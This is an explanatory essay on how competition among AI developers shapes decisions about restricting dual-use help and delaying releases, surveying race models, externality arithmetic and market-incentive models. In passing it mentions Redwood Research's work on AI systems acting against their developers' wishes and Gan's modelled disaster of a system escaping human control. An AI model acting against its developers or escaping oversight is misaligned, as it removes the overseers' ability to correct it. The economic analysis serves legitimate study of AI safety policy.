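# Competitive pressure on AI developers: limiting helpfulness or accepting risk

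## The choice developers face and the argument that competition decides it

An AI developer, meaning a company that trains and sells general-purpose AI models, has to decide which requests its systems will carry out. The decision is hardest for dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A hospital's security engineer might submit that request with the source code of the hospital's patient-record server so that she can repair the flaws before anyone exploits them. An extortionist might submit the same request with a copy of the same code so that he can break in, lock the records and demand payment. The correct answer to both requests is the same list of flaws.

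The developer sees the request, the pasted code, the earlier conversation and whatever the account reveals, such as a company e-mail address or a history of past requests. It does not see who runs the server or what the sender will do with the list. The word "my" doesn't prove ownership, since anyone can paste in code that somebody else wrote. The subject matter doesn't help much either, because defensive and offensive security work often rely on the same underlying knowledge and methods, as OpenAI notes in another post. The company runs automated classifiers to look for suspicious activity, and it warns that they may affect security professionals while it adjusts them.

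If the system lists the flaws, it is helpful to both senders. Helpfulness is how fully and how well a system does what its user asks. The extortionist's next step is misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others. Developers respond to misuse with safeguards, which are any measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as training a model to refuse, automatic filters and account checks. When a safeguard stops the engineer, the result is a false refusal, which is a refusal or a deliberately weaker answer given to a legitimate user.

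The developer cannot judge each request on its facts, so it has to choose a policy for everyone who might send the same request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message and asking which reply would be best for all of them together. For some tasks, the right policy is to refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders intend harm, because the answer adds little to what they could already do or greatly benefits the other users.

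### The argument

The claim that competition pushes this policy towards permissiveness rests on four premises.

1. Customers reward help. They pay for a system that does what they ask, and false refusals give them a reason to leave.
2. Purpose is hidden. Because the developer cannot reliably separate the engineer from the extortionist, limiting harmful help also limits legitimate help.
3. A rival with fewer restrictions takes the customers who leave.
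4. Much of the harm from misuse falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customer.
5. Therefore each developer accepts more risk of misuse than developers would accept if they could choose jointly.

Economists call the harm to outsiders an externality, a term for any effect, good or bad, that a transaction has on people outside it. The buyer and seller have little reason to take such effects into account. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They write that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Their example is a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect.

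A little algebra shows how much the argument needs. Let a share *p* of the people who send a given request mean harm. Answering creates a benefit *B* for each legitimate sender and a harm *H* for each malicious one. Counting everyone, answering is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*.

The developer, though, collects only a fraction *b* of the benefit, as revenue, and bears only a fraction *h* of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost reputation. It gains from answering when

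(1 − *p*)*bB* > *phH*.

So the developer answers too readily if *h* is smaller than *b*, and refuses too readily if *h* is larger. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 senders are malicious, and answering creates $100 of benefit for each legitimate sender and $20,000 of harm for each malicious one. Answering everybody creates $99,000 of benefit and $200,000 of harm, so society would be better off if the developer refused everybody. But a developer that collects a tenth of the benefit and bears a fiftieth of the harm gains $9,900 and loses only $4,000, so it answers.

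A monopolist would make the same mistake, so the externality can produce too much risk even without competition. Competition increases the revenue a developer can lose by refusing. An engineer who is wrongly refused may move her hospital's whole account to another company, which would lose the developer far more than the fee for one answer. Competition also makes refusal less effective, because the extortionist can put the same question to another company, and a refusal that only sends him there prevents little harm. This second effect would matter even to a developer that fully counted the harm to outsiders.

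The phrase "choose jointly" in the conclusion therefore needs qualifying. If developers could bind one another to the same restriction, they would no longer lose customers by adopting it, and the extortionist would have fewer AI systems to try. But they would still have no commercial reason to take the harm to hospitals into account, so an agreement would fix the part of the problem that competition causes but might not fix the rest.

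Helpfulness can also have positive externalities. When the engineer patches the server, patients benefit in ways the developer's fee does not reflect. If such uncounted benefits are large, a developer could be too restrictive. Anthropic makes the related argument that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", because refusals can harm both the people who needed an answer and the company's reputation. Anthropic also writes that it needs Claude to be helpful in order to operate as a company, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but that does not undermine the point about uncounted benefits. Whether *h* is smaller than *b* is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a question about household chemicals and a request for a working exploit. It also depends on the courts, and Bengio and colleagues regard it as uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose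 AI, since responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

People who make the argument often add that the gains from permissive AI go to the owners of AI companies and to powerful users, while the population at large bears the costs. This does not follow from the premises above. Patients and ordinary users also benefit from a helpful system, and there could be too much misuse even if its gains were widely spread. The claim also does not depend on misuse. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, count it as an externality when AI systems displace workers without generating enough new jobs, which lowers wages and adds to inequality. That harm comes from lawful customers using the product as intended, so even a perfect filter against extortionists would not prevent it. Anthropic raises a political version of the worry. People who seized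 power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and advanced AI could do the work of those who might have refused.

### Restricting a system and delaying it

Developers decide separately how much a released system will do and how long to test it before release, though writers on competition and safety often treat these as one decision. The first decision includes whether the system lists all the flaws, lists some of them, or declines. A developer can test for months and then sell a permissive product, or release a system quickly with strict filters.

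Both decisions involve what is usually called an alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making a system safe rather than merely useful. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into performance taxes, where the safer model does worse than an unaligned one; development taxes, which cover researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback; and time-to-deployment taxes, the calendar time needed to turn a raw trained model into one that is aligned enough. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had earlier drawn a similar division from the buyer's side of the market, separating competition on performance, cost and date. In both schemes, false refusals count as lost performance and longer testing counts as delay.

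The argument about competition applies differently to false refusals and delays. False refusals keep annoying particular customers for as long as the restriction stays, but the developer can loosen a filter within days if sales suffer. A delay affects no one customer in particular, but it leaves a period in which a rival's model is the best one on sale, and the developer cannot recover that time. The premise about hidden purpose, illustrated by the engineer and the extortionist, does not apply to delay, because a developer that tests for three more months withholds the model from everybody, whatever they want it for.

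Evidence about one decision is thus weak evidence about the other. Bengio and colleagues write that a company can lose market share because of safety, and give the example of a developer that postpones a release for additional testing and falls behind less cautious competitors. They are more tentative about restrictions, listing a "potential" trade-off between stronger safeguards and usefulness as a challenge for policymakers. Neither passage measures how many customers a developer loses.

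### Whose goals the system serves

Korinek, an economist, and Balwit, then a researcher at Oxford, provide terms for the premise about outsiders. They call an AI system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to other people. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, learns that it is making politics more polarised, and changes nothing. The system is directly aligned because it does exactly what he wanted, but it is not socially aligned.

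In the hospital example, a system that finds the flaws for the extortionist works perfectly by the direct standard. Engineering that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful to him. Korinek and Balwit expect developers to solve the direct problem first, because that gets them the outcomes they want, and warn that social alignment "may be an afterthought".

They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and acknowledge in a footnote that these can be different parties. With commercial AI models, they nearly always are. The developer trains the model, a customer gives it instructions, and a third person suffers if the instructions are bad. A refusal therefore means the developer is opposing its own customer to protect a stranger, which is awkward for any business and more so when a competitor's model would comply.

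Korinek and Balwit's account complicates the argument in two further ways. First, social alignment means striking the balance that society would choose. This does not require eliminating every externality, since some harm may be worth accepting for the sake of the benefit. Second, society often has no settled choice. Korinek and Balwit describe social preferences as a partial ordering, in which people agree on how to rank some outcomes (saving lives, for instance) and disagree about others. Nearly everyone would refuse a known extortionist, but people do not agree on how many engineers it is worth turning away to stop one. Developers therefore have no fixed benchmark for "too much risk" in the cases where they most need one.

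The same work describes both benefits and harms of competition. When two corporations compete fiercely and one improves its AI system, it takes market share from the other. This is a negative externality for the competitor, but society permits it as long as consumers benefit and the companies obey the law. An objection to competition therefore has to rest on harm to people outside the market, not on a cautious developer's lost sales.

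### Two reasons for accepting the risk

A developer that answers the extortionist may do so reluctantly or without much concern. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, names both situations. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the concerns of people who worry about a risk, but constraints force it to build and deploy anyway. It may believe, for instance, that a competitor a year behind would do great damage by catching up. Under "limited political will", the developer gives the risk much less priority, and concerned staff or outsiders can win only limited concessions. Redwood is writing about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, but the distinction also applies to misuse by customers.

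The two developers look alike from outside, because both loosen their filters when a rival does and both can truthfully say that they operate in a competitive market. Anthropic writes that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure". A reasonable developer under pressure would write this, but it would also be convenient for a company that cared less, so readers can't use such statements to tell which explanation is correct.

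A developer's conduct is more telling, especially when competitive pressure eases. According to Redwood's analysis, a rushed reasonable developer that gains a more comfortable lead should use more of it for safety, although the effect is weaker than one might expect because advances leak between companies through products and hires. A developer with little concern about risk has no such reason to slow down. An agreement that binds all competitors lets a reluctant developer act on its own judgement, but it helps much less with an indifferent one, which would need convincing evidence of the risk, or pressure from employees, regulators or the law. Redwood also warns that a company under such pressure tends to adopt whatever measures satisfy the people applying it, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

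### Which evidence bears on which premise

Market cases are the most direct test of the claims that customers reward help and that rivals pick up those who leave. In 2026 several developers restricted capable models, and customers and competitors responded. Economic models of buyers who value safety show when customers would not reward help. Where users' purposes are hidden, the relevant evidence is how often systems refuse legitimate requests and how often they let harmful ones through. Verified access programmes, which give a less restricted system to users who have proved their identity or purpose, test whether purpose has to stay hidden.

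Race models, in which developers trade safety against the chance of being first, examine whether the argument's conclusion follows from its premises. They can show that certain assumptions, mostly about speed, lead to excessive risk, but not that those assumptions hold. Experiments test the same step by observing how competing people and competing AI models behave, though with small stakes and simplified rules. Comparing what companies promised with what they then did helps to distinguish developers under pressure from developers that give the risk less weight. The closest parallels to the claim that owners gain while the population bears the losses are historical cases, in which enough time has passed for the gains and losses to become visible.

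## Models of developers racing for a prize

Economists use race models to work out whether companies that each pursue their own interests would together take more risk than they want. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. Most race models concern the speed of development rather than what a released system will do, so they bear more directly on delay than on false refusals.

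### A worked game

This game uses invented numbers for illustration. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If they differ, the fast one wins 80% of the time. The winner's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if the winner was careful and a 25% chance if it was fast. The winner collects 100 if there is no disaster, and the loser gets nothing.

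When both are careful, each wins half the time and keeps the prize in 95% of its wins, so each can expect 47.5. When both are fast, each can expect 37.5. A fast developer with a careful rival has a 60% chance of winning safely (0.8 × 0.75), so it can expect 60. The careful rival has a 19% chance (0.2 × 0.95), so it can expect 19.

| Expected payoff to a developer that is | Rival careful | Rival fast |
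|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| Fast | 60 | 37.5 |

Each developer expects more from going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and expect 37.5 each, although each would expect 47.5 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

So far a disaster costs the developers only the prize. Suppose it also costs each of them an amount *D*, including the one that lost the race, perhaps because the government shuts down the whole industry. The probability of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 21% if one is fast and 25% if both are. If both are careful, a developer that switches to fast gains 12.5 in expected prize money but raises the risk by 16 percentage points, so it stays careful if 0.16*D* is more than 12.5, or *D* is above about 78. If both are fast, a developer that switches to careful gives up 18.5 in expected prize money and lowers the risk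 by only 4 points, so it switches only if 0.04*D* is more than 18.5, or *D* is above about 462.

Only racing is stable below 78, and only caution is stable above 462. Between those values both are stable, and the result depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

The upper threshold is so high because a developer with a fast rival can do little about the risk. At a *D* of 400, each company loses four times the value of the prize in a disaster, and racing is still stable. The size of a disaster affects a developer's decision only to the extent that the decision changes the disaster's probability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which the risk term appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even an enormous catastrophe does not slow the race. The same would happen in the worked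 game if the risk were 25% whatever a developer chose. The result therefore has little bearing on disasters that a developer can make noticeably more or less likely.

*D* includes only the developers' own losses, so harm to outsiders, such as a hospital's patients, counts toward *D* only when the developers lose something as a result.

### Rivalry and skill

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful, and each has an incentive to skimp on safety if that helps it finish first. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) points out that the model also assumes that all the other teams stop once one succeeds, and that only the successful team's safety choice determines whether there is a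 disaster. The worked game makes the same two assumptions.

Armstrong and his co-authors find that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. In the worked game, suppose that a developer dislikes or fears its rival, and so loses a further 50 whenever that rival wins safely. The threshold below which only racing is stable rises from 78 to about 167, and the threshold above which only caution is stable rises from 462 to about 744. A developer that would have been careful against a neutral competitor can therefore end up racing against one it dislikes or fears.

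Skill works in the opposite direction. If talent mostly decided the race, so that going fast raised the chance of winning only to 55%, a fast developer with a careful rival could expect 41.25, less than the 47.5 from mutual caution. A careful developer with a fast rival could expect 42.75, more than the 37.5 from racing too. Both would be careful even with a *D* of zero. The dilemma therefore depends on the payoff table's assumption that cutting corners is an effective way to get ahead.

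### Racing and keeping pace with safety

In the worked game each developer chooses once, but real developers can watch a rival and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do so. At every moment each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is a probability of disaster per unit of time. The hazard stays the same or grows as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

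Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*), where α > β > 0. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, but equal progress by both firms raises profit for both.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are tied advance along the safety threshold. They summarise the danger as an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as under the actual risks.

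- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A racing firm moves ahead of safety at the rate 1 − *g*. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and a smaller hazard doesn't outweigh this gain. If a rival will race regardless, a firm that slows gives up the profit growth from its own capability, (1 − *g*)α, and the rival's progress still hurts it as much. So the hazard must be larger to make a firm slow down alone than to make both firms better off pacing.

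In one example, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and the discount rate is 3, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Against a rival that always races, a leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit flow by racing immediately and 0.3396 by letting the rival catch up and then racing. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race immediately. Permanent pacing from a level start would have been worth 0.4 to each competitor.

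These three ranges resemble those of the worked game, except at low risk. In the worked game, both developers would have preferred mutual caution. Below Fudenberg and Koh's lower boundary, both firms earn more from racing together than from pacing together, so neither would want an agreement to slow down. Any case for slowing the firms then has to rest on harm to outsiders, which the model leaves out.

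Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. Safety research therefore encourages restraint indirectly, by shortening the wait for firms that hold back. But if the hazard rises in proportion to how far a firm is above the safety threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. A leader that starts far above the threshold may also keep racing, because it would have to give up too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up, and its existing system would remain dangerous in the meantime.

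### How much of the speed comes from the prize

A developer may hurry because it wants the prize, because it prefers earlier profits, or because others bear part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates and quantifies these reasons. Its model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

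A developer's expected payoff is the product of three things: the probability that nobody causes a disaster, a discount for the time the developer takes to arrive, and the value of its business plus its chance of the commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves that chance. In the baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan's central quantity is the hurdle, the reduction in hazard that a developer demands before it accepts one more month of delay. If the developers chose a common research share to maximise their joint payoff, the hurdle would be the monthly discount rate, *r*. For each of *N* competing developers it is

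*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is *Nr* because each developer counts only one *N*th of the hazard that it adds. The second is the reward for taking the prize from rivals. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting supplies 0.25 points, the uncounted hazard 0.5 and the contest 7.5.

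In the baseline, racing developers finish the period in 18 months with a 75% probability of disaster. Under a common rule they take 69 months and the probability is about 6%. Removing only the contest lowers the probability from 75% to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each developer count all the hazard it adds lowers it to 33%. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, 39% if he removes it second, and 65% on average. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds also gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger.

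These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risks. The 75% probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research and sets κ to produce that result, which largely determines how much of the hurdle the contest has to supply. When he starts from a 25% probability of disaster, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. If the probability is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, though Gan notes that the probability given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the unconditional one. His work is better evidence that the two forces reinforce each other than for any particular percentage.

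### More developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed increases a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but slows arrival. The model supports the intuition that more competing developers mean more risk. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend a larger share of it on speed, and the risk of doom when AGI arrives rises.

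They also identify a critical market size above which reaching AGI has a negative rather than positive expected value for firms, yet they still race. The worked game shows how this can happen. At a *D* of 400, two fast developers each expect 37.5 − 100, or −62.5, so both would prefer that nobody built the system. But a developer that left while its rival stayed fast would expect −100, because it would still face a 25% risk of disaster and have no chance of the prize. Dziuda gave the same reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, saying that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, "so, they may as well participate".

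Extra resources always bring the expected arrival forward, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, firms in a market with few competitors may use additional resources to improve safety as well as capability. Limiting everyone's computing power could therefore be counterproductive in a concentrated industry.

Polborn's earlier paper, written alone, has nearly the opposite result about numbers. There each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the loosest choice anyone makes sets the probability of disaster for everybody. If *x* is a developer's looseness, *F* the probability of disaster at the loosest level chosen, *v* the value of winning and *m* the decisiveness of an advantage, its expected payoff is

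(1 − *F*) × *v* × *xᵐ* / (sum of all developers' *xᵐ*) − *F*.

The model sets the loss from a disaster at 1. Any developer more restrictive than its loosest rival loses ground without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all developers are equally loose, even those that care a great deal about disaster. The developer that values winning most determines how strict that shared level can be.

A single developer would choose a completely safe level because it has nobody to beat. Polborn derives a formula for the lowest equilibrium probability of disaster with two or more developers, assuming that risk rises linearly with looseness. Setting *v* at 0.1, so that the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a disaster, gives these values.

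| Developers | Probability of disaster, *m* = 3 | Probability of disaster, *m* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Two competitors are the worst case. With more competitors, a slightly looser system is less likely to beat all the others, but a disaster is just as bad for the developer that causes it. This result holds as long as no developer values winning more than it fears disaster. The table also shows that decisiveness matters much more than the number of competitors. The table gives the best equilibrium, but maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too.

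As the number of developers increases from two to three to four, Gan's hurdle rises from 5.0% a month to 8.3% and 10.6%, and the probability of disaster rises from 53% to 75% and 81%. That calculation keeps the industry's total hazard constant at a given research share, so each added developer bears a smaller part of the hazard it creates. If each developer instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, individual developers can slow down as rivals enter, much as in Polborn's model. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan computes, from one developer to five, because there are more sources of danger.

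The disagreement therefore depends largely on how the total danger changes with the number of developers. In Polborn's model, a tenth developer adds no danger unless its restrictions are looser than those of the other nine. Misuse partly fits that description, since an extortionist needs only one system that will help him. But Polborn holds the most reckless developer's preferences constant as the number of developers grows. In practice, each new entrant raises the chance that one will care less about misuse than every existing company does, and one such entrant would loosen restrictions throughout Polborn's model.

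Policymakers may also have less choice over the number of competing teams than these comparisons suggest. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a winner-takes-all race in which every entrant must pay for research whether or not it wins. In this model, only the most competitive teams take part.

### What rivals know about each other

The models also seem to give conflicting results on transparency. Armstrong and his co-authors find that the risk increases as teams know more about each other, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

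The two results concern different kinds of knowledge. In *Racing to the precipice*, each team makes a single decision about safety, and nobody can respond afterwards. Information about a rival's position can reveal a close race, where a small sacrifice of safety might decide the winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and each holds back because it expects the other to notice a sprint and start racing too.

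In their extension with hidden capabilities, a firm's new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly switches from the pacing speed to full speed gains an advantage of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival finds out, and the rival cannot erase it by racing later. Firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag when hazards are low, but can sustain it at every lag when hazards are high. At intermediate hazards, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag.

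The maximum lag can depend heavily on how dangerous the technology is. With the parameters of the earlier example but a constant hazard, their equations give a maximum of about 0.61 when the hazard is 0.9 and about 0.09 when it is 0.6, measured in the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Firms have less reason to hold back when the technology is less dangerous, so a much shorter lag is enough to end their restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could reduce the lag by tracking internal models before release.

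Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, which removes the contest. Each developer's research also advances every developer's capabilities, so each bears all the hazard its research adds, and developers slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, developers publish with delays and keep some research private. The disaster in Gan's model is a system escaping human control, so the result excludes harm from people who misuse published findings.

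### One developer's promise

If developers race because of what they expect of each other, a credible promise might change their behavior. In the worked game, the effect of a promise depends heavily on *D*, the loss from a disaster. Suppose one developer irrevocably commits to being careful. When *D* is 400, its rival can expect 27.5 from being careful and −24 from being fast, so it is careful too, and both do much better than the −62.5 each could expect if both raced. When *D* is 50, the rival can expect 45 from being careful and 49.5 from being fast, so it races. The developer that made the promise can then expect 8.5, compared with 25 if both had raced.

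According to UChicago Harris's account, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that when one company convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that companies may call for regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, and not purely out of public spirit.

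In Gan's model, a promise by a single company reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. When one of three developers cuts its research from 50% of computing to the common-rule share of 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only to 35%. The probability of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If one of the three cuts its research only slightly, its rivals speed up when the prize is worth less than three times the business each surviving developer would keep anyway. A voluntary pledge by all three to adopt the common share would not hold, because each could gain by breaking it.

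Governments or industry bodies could punish unsafe development, but the penalties can also stop useful work. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares two kinds of sanction using simulations of many interacting developers. Punishing all unsafe behaviour reduces it where it does harm, but suppresses beneficial innovation under other conditions. Punishing only developers that break a voluntary commitment greatly reduces harmful behaviour and avoids that over-regulation.

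### Short races and long ones

That comparison builds on a race model that The Anh Han and co-authors set out in *To regulate or not* (2019). The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population of developers. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff and moves more slowly than an unsafe one. The unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out what it has earned but does not affect its rivals. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) also includes developers that follow a conditional strategy, alongside those that are always safe or always unsafe.

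*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) explains that when developers can reach the target quickly, those who ignore safety completely can always take the big prize from safe competitors. In a long race, the prize is smaller relative to what a developer earns along the way.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a safe developer earns 4 per round, while an unsafe one earns 5 per round plus a single prize of 100 but has a 60% chance of losing everything. If both earn for 5 rounds, the unsafe developer can expect 0.4 × 125, or 50, and the safe one has 20. If both earn for 50 rounds, the unsafe developer can expect 140 and the safe one has 200. Their expected totals are equal at 20 rounds.

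Developers' beliefs about how long the race will last can matter as much as its actual length. A company that thinks the decisive system is a year away has reason to take risks it would reject if it expected decades of ordinary business.

### When there is more than one winner

Most of these models give a large prize to whoever comes first. The worked game changes considerably if, without a disaster, the winner collects 70 and the other developer 30. A fast developer with a careful rival can then expect 47.7, barely more than the 47.5 from mutual caution. Caution becomes stable when *D* is just over 1 instead of 78, and racing stops being stable at 155 instead of 462.

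In Polborn's formula, a developer's chance of winning can also represent its share of the market. *m* then measures how far customers concentrate on the strongest product. If *m* is high enough, all developers choose maximum recklessness, even when winning is worth very little compared with avoiding disaster. Developers gain little extra business from loosening restrictions when *m* is low. The pressure therefore depends on how many customers switch when one product becomes slightly better, which researchers can study using market evidence.

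*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma case for racing. It argues that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest, because racing makes opponents more likely to race and the winner may gain less than supporters of racing expect. Whether this is true of a company depends on its investors and customers, and a company might race for an ordinary commercial lead without expecting to dominate the world.

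### When the disaster does not hit everyone

The worked game suggests that developers have more reason to be careful when a disaster harms only the developer whose system caused it than when it harms all developers equally. If only the responsible developer bears the loss *D*, caution becomes stable at about 71, close to the original 78, but racing stops being stable at about 161, far below the original 462. A careful developer no longer bears the loss from its rival's disaster, so it has more to gain from switching to caution while the rival races. At a *D* of 200, for example, racing is stable only if the disaster harms all developers.

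If the disaster falls entirely on outsiders, *D* is zero and both developers race. After misuse, a court could make the responsible company pay, a public backlash could damage the whole industry, or the victims could bear the loss themselves. In this game, making the responsible developer liable therefore discourages racing more than an equally large loss to every company. Such liability requires tracing the harm to a particular system, which may be difficult when an extortionist has used several.

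### When speed does not cost safety

The dilemma also disappears if a developer can be fast without being less safe. If a fast winner in the worked game caused disaster only 5% of the time, both developers would go fast and expect 47.5, the same as if both were cautious. In Gan's model, developers can instead take extra computing for capability research from customer services, while safety research keeps its 5% share. Speed still adds danger there, because developers reach each level of capability with less accumulated safety knowledge. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow development.

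Racing developers also offset part of the benefit of more safety work by going faster. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of disaster falls from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share.

Restricting a released system involves a different tradeoff. Polborn's model is the closest of these models to that decision, because his developers weaken their market position when they limit what their systems may do. That loss corresponds to losing the account of the engineer who takes her hospital's business elsewhere after a false refusal. But the only benefit of restriction in his model is a lower chance of disaster, and the same is true of safety in the worked game. No customer in either model chooses a product because it is safer, though other economic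 models include customers who will pay for safety.

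## Models of developers selling to customers who value safety

The main economic argument that competition raises safety is that developers can earn money by making their systems safer. For example, if a chatbot on a travel agency's website gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and a regulator may fine it. Agencies will therefore pay more for a system that makes fewer such mistakes.

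The agency would also rather have a chatbot that declines to give legal advice than one that gives bad advice. Such refusals can be a selling point for a company whose chatbot speaks to the public on its behalf, even though a refusal is a defect for the hospital engineer who needs a list of flaws.

### One provider and several competing clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells several competing companies, such as rival travel agencies, access to the same AI model. Events happen in this order.

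1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each client decides how much further safety training to do for its own use.
4. The clients compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Only the clients pay for accidents. A client's cost of producing one unit is

*a* + *b*/*E*^β,

where *E* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly it does so. *E* equals *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the client's own data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data help less with a client's particular task. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety: a safer model saves the clients money, and bargaining gives the provider part of the saving.

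Suppose six clients sell fairly similar products (0.75 on Tsoy's scale, where products near 1 are almost interchangeable). By Tsoy's equations, if one client raises its profit by $10 through better safety, its five rivals lose a total of $7.50, because the safer company's lower costs let it take sales from them. The industry gains only $2.50, but the client decides based on its own $10 gain, so it invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If β is 1, so that doubling the training data halves accident costs, each client's model ends up with twice the safety training that would maximise that total.

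In these models, clients spend money on safety because they want to take business from rivals, the same desire that makes developers hurry in race models.

More competitors do not necessarily mean more safety, though. With the same parameters, going from two clients to six lowers the amount of safety training each client aims for by about 24%, because each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. The provider's incentive grows with the number of clients, since one improvement helps them all, and with enough clients the provider may do all the safety training itself.

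The provider may nevertheless invest too little, because it pays the full cost of its own training but receives only part of the benefit through fees. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, ρ is one half and clients pay a flat subscription, the provider collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. If it instead charges by the token, the unit of text a model processes, it collects about an eighth. A token fee raises the client's cost per sale and weakens its position against rivals, so every $1 the provider receives costs the client about $1.39.

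The clients would gain by paying the provider to do more, but each bargains separately. As long as they still add their own training, the finished products are no less safe when the provider does too little. But the six companies each pay separately for work that the provider could have done once.

### How far these results reach

In Tsoy's model, competition between clients raises safety. When Tsoy adds several rival providers and assumes that clients find it costly to switch between them, fees fall but the amount of safety training stays the same. The model therefore gives no reason to think that competition between developers improves safety.

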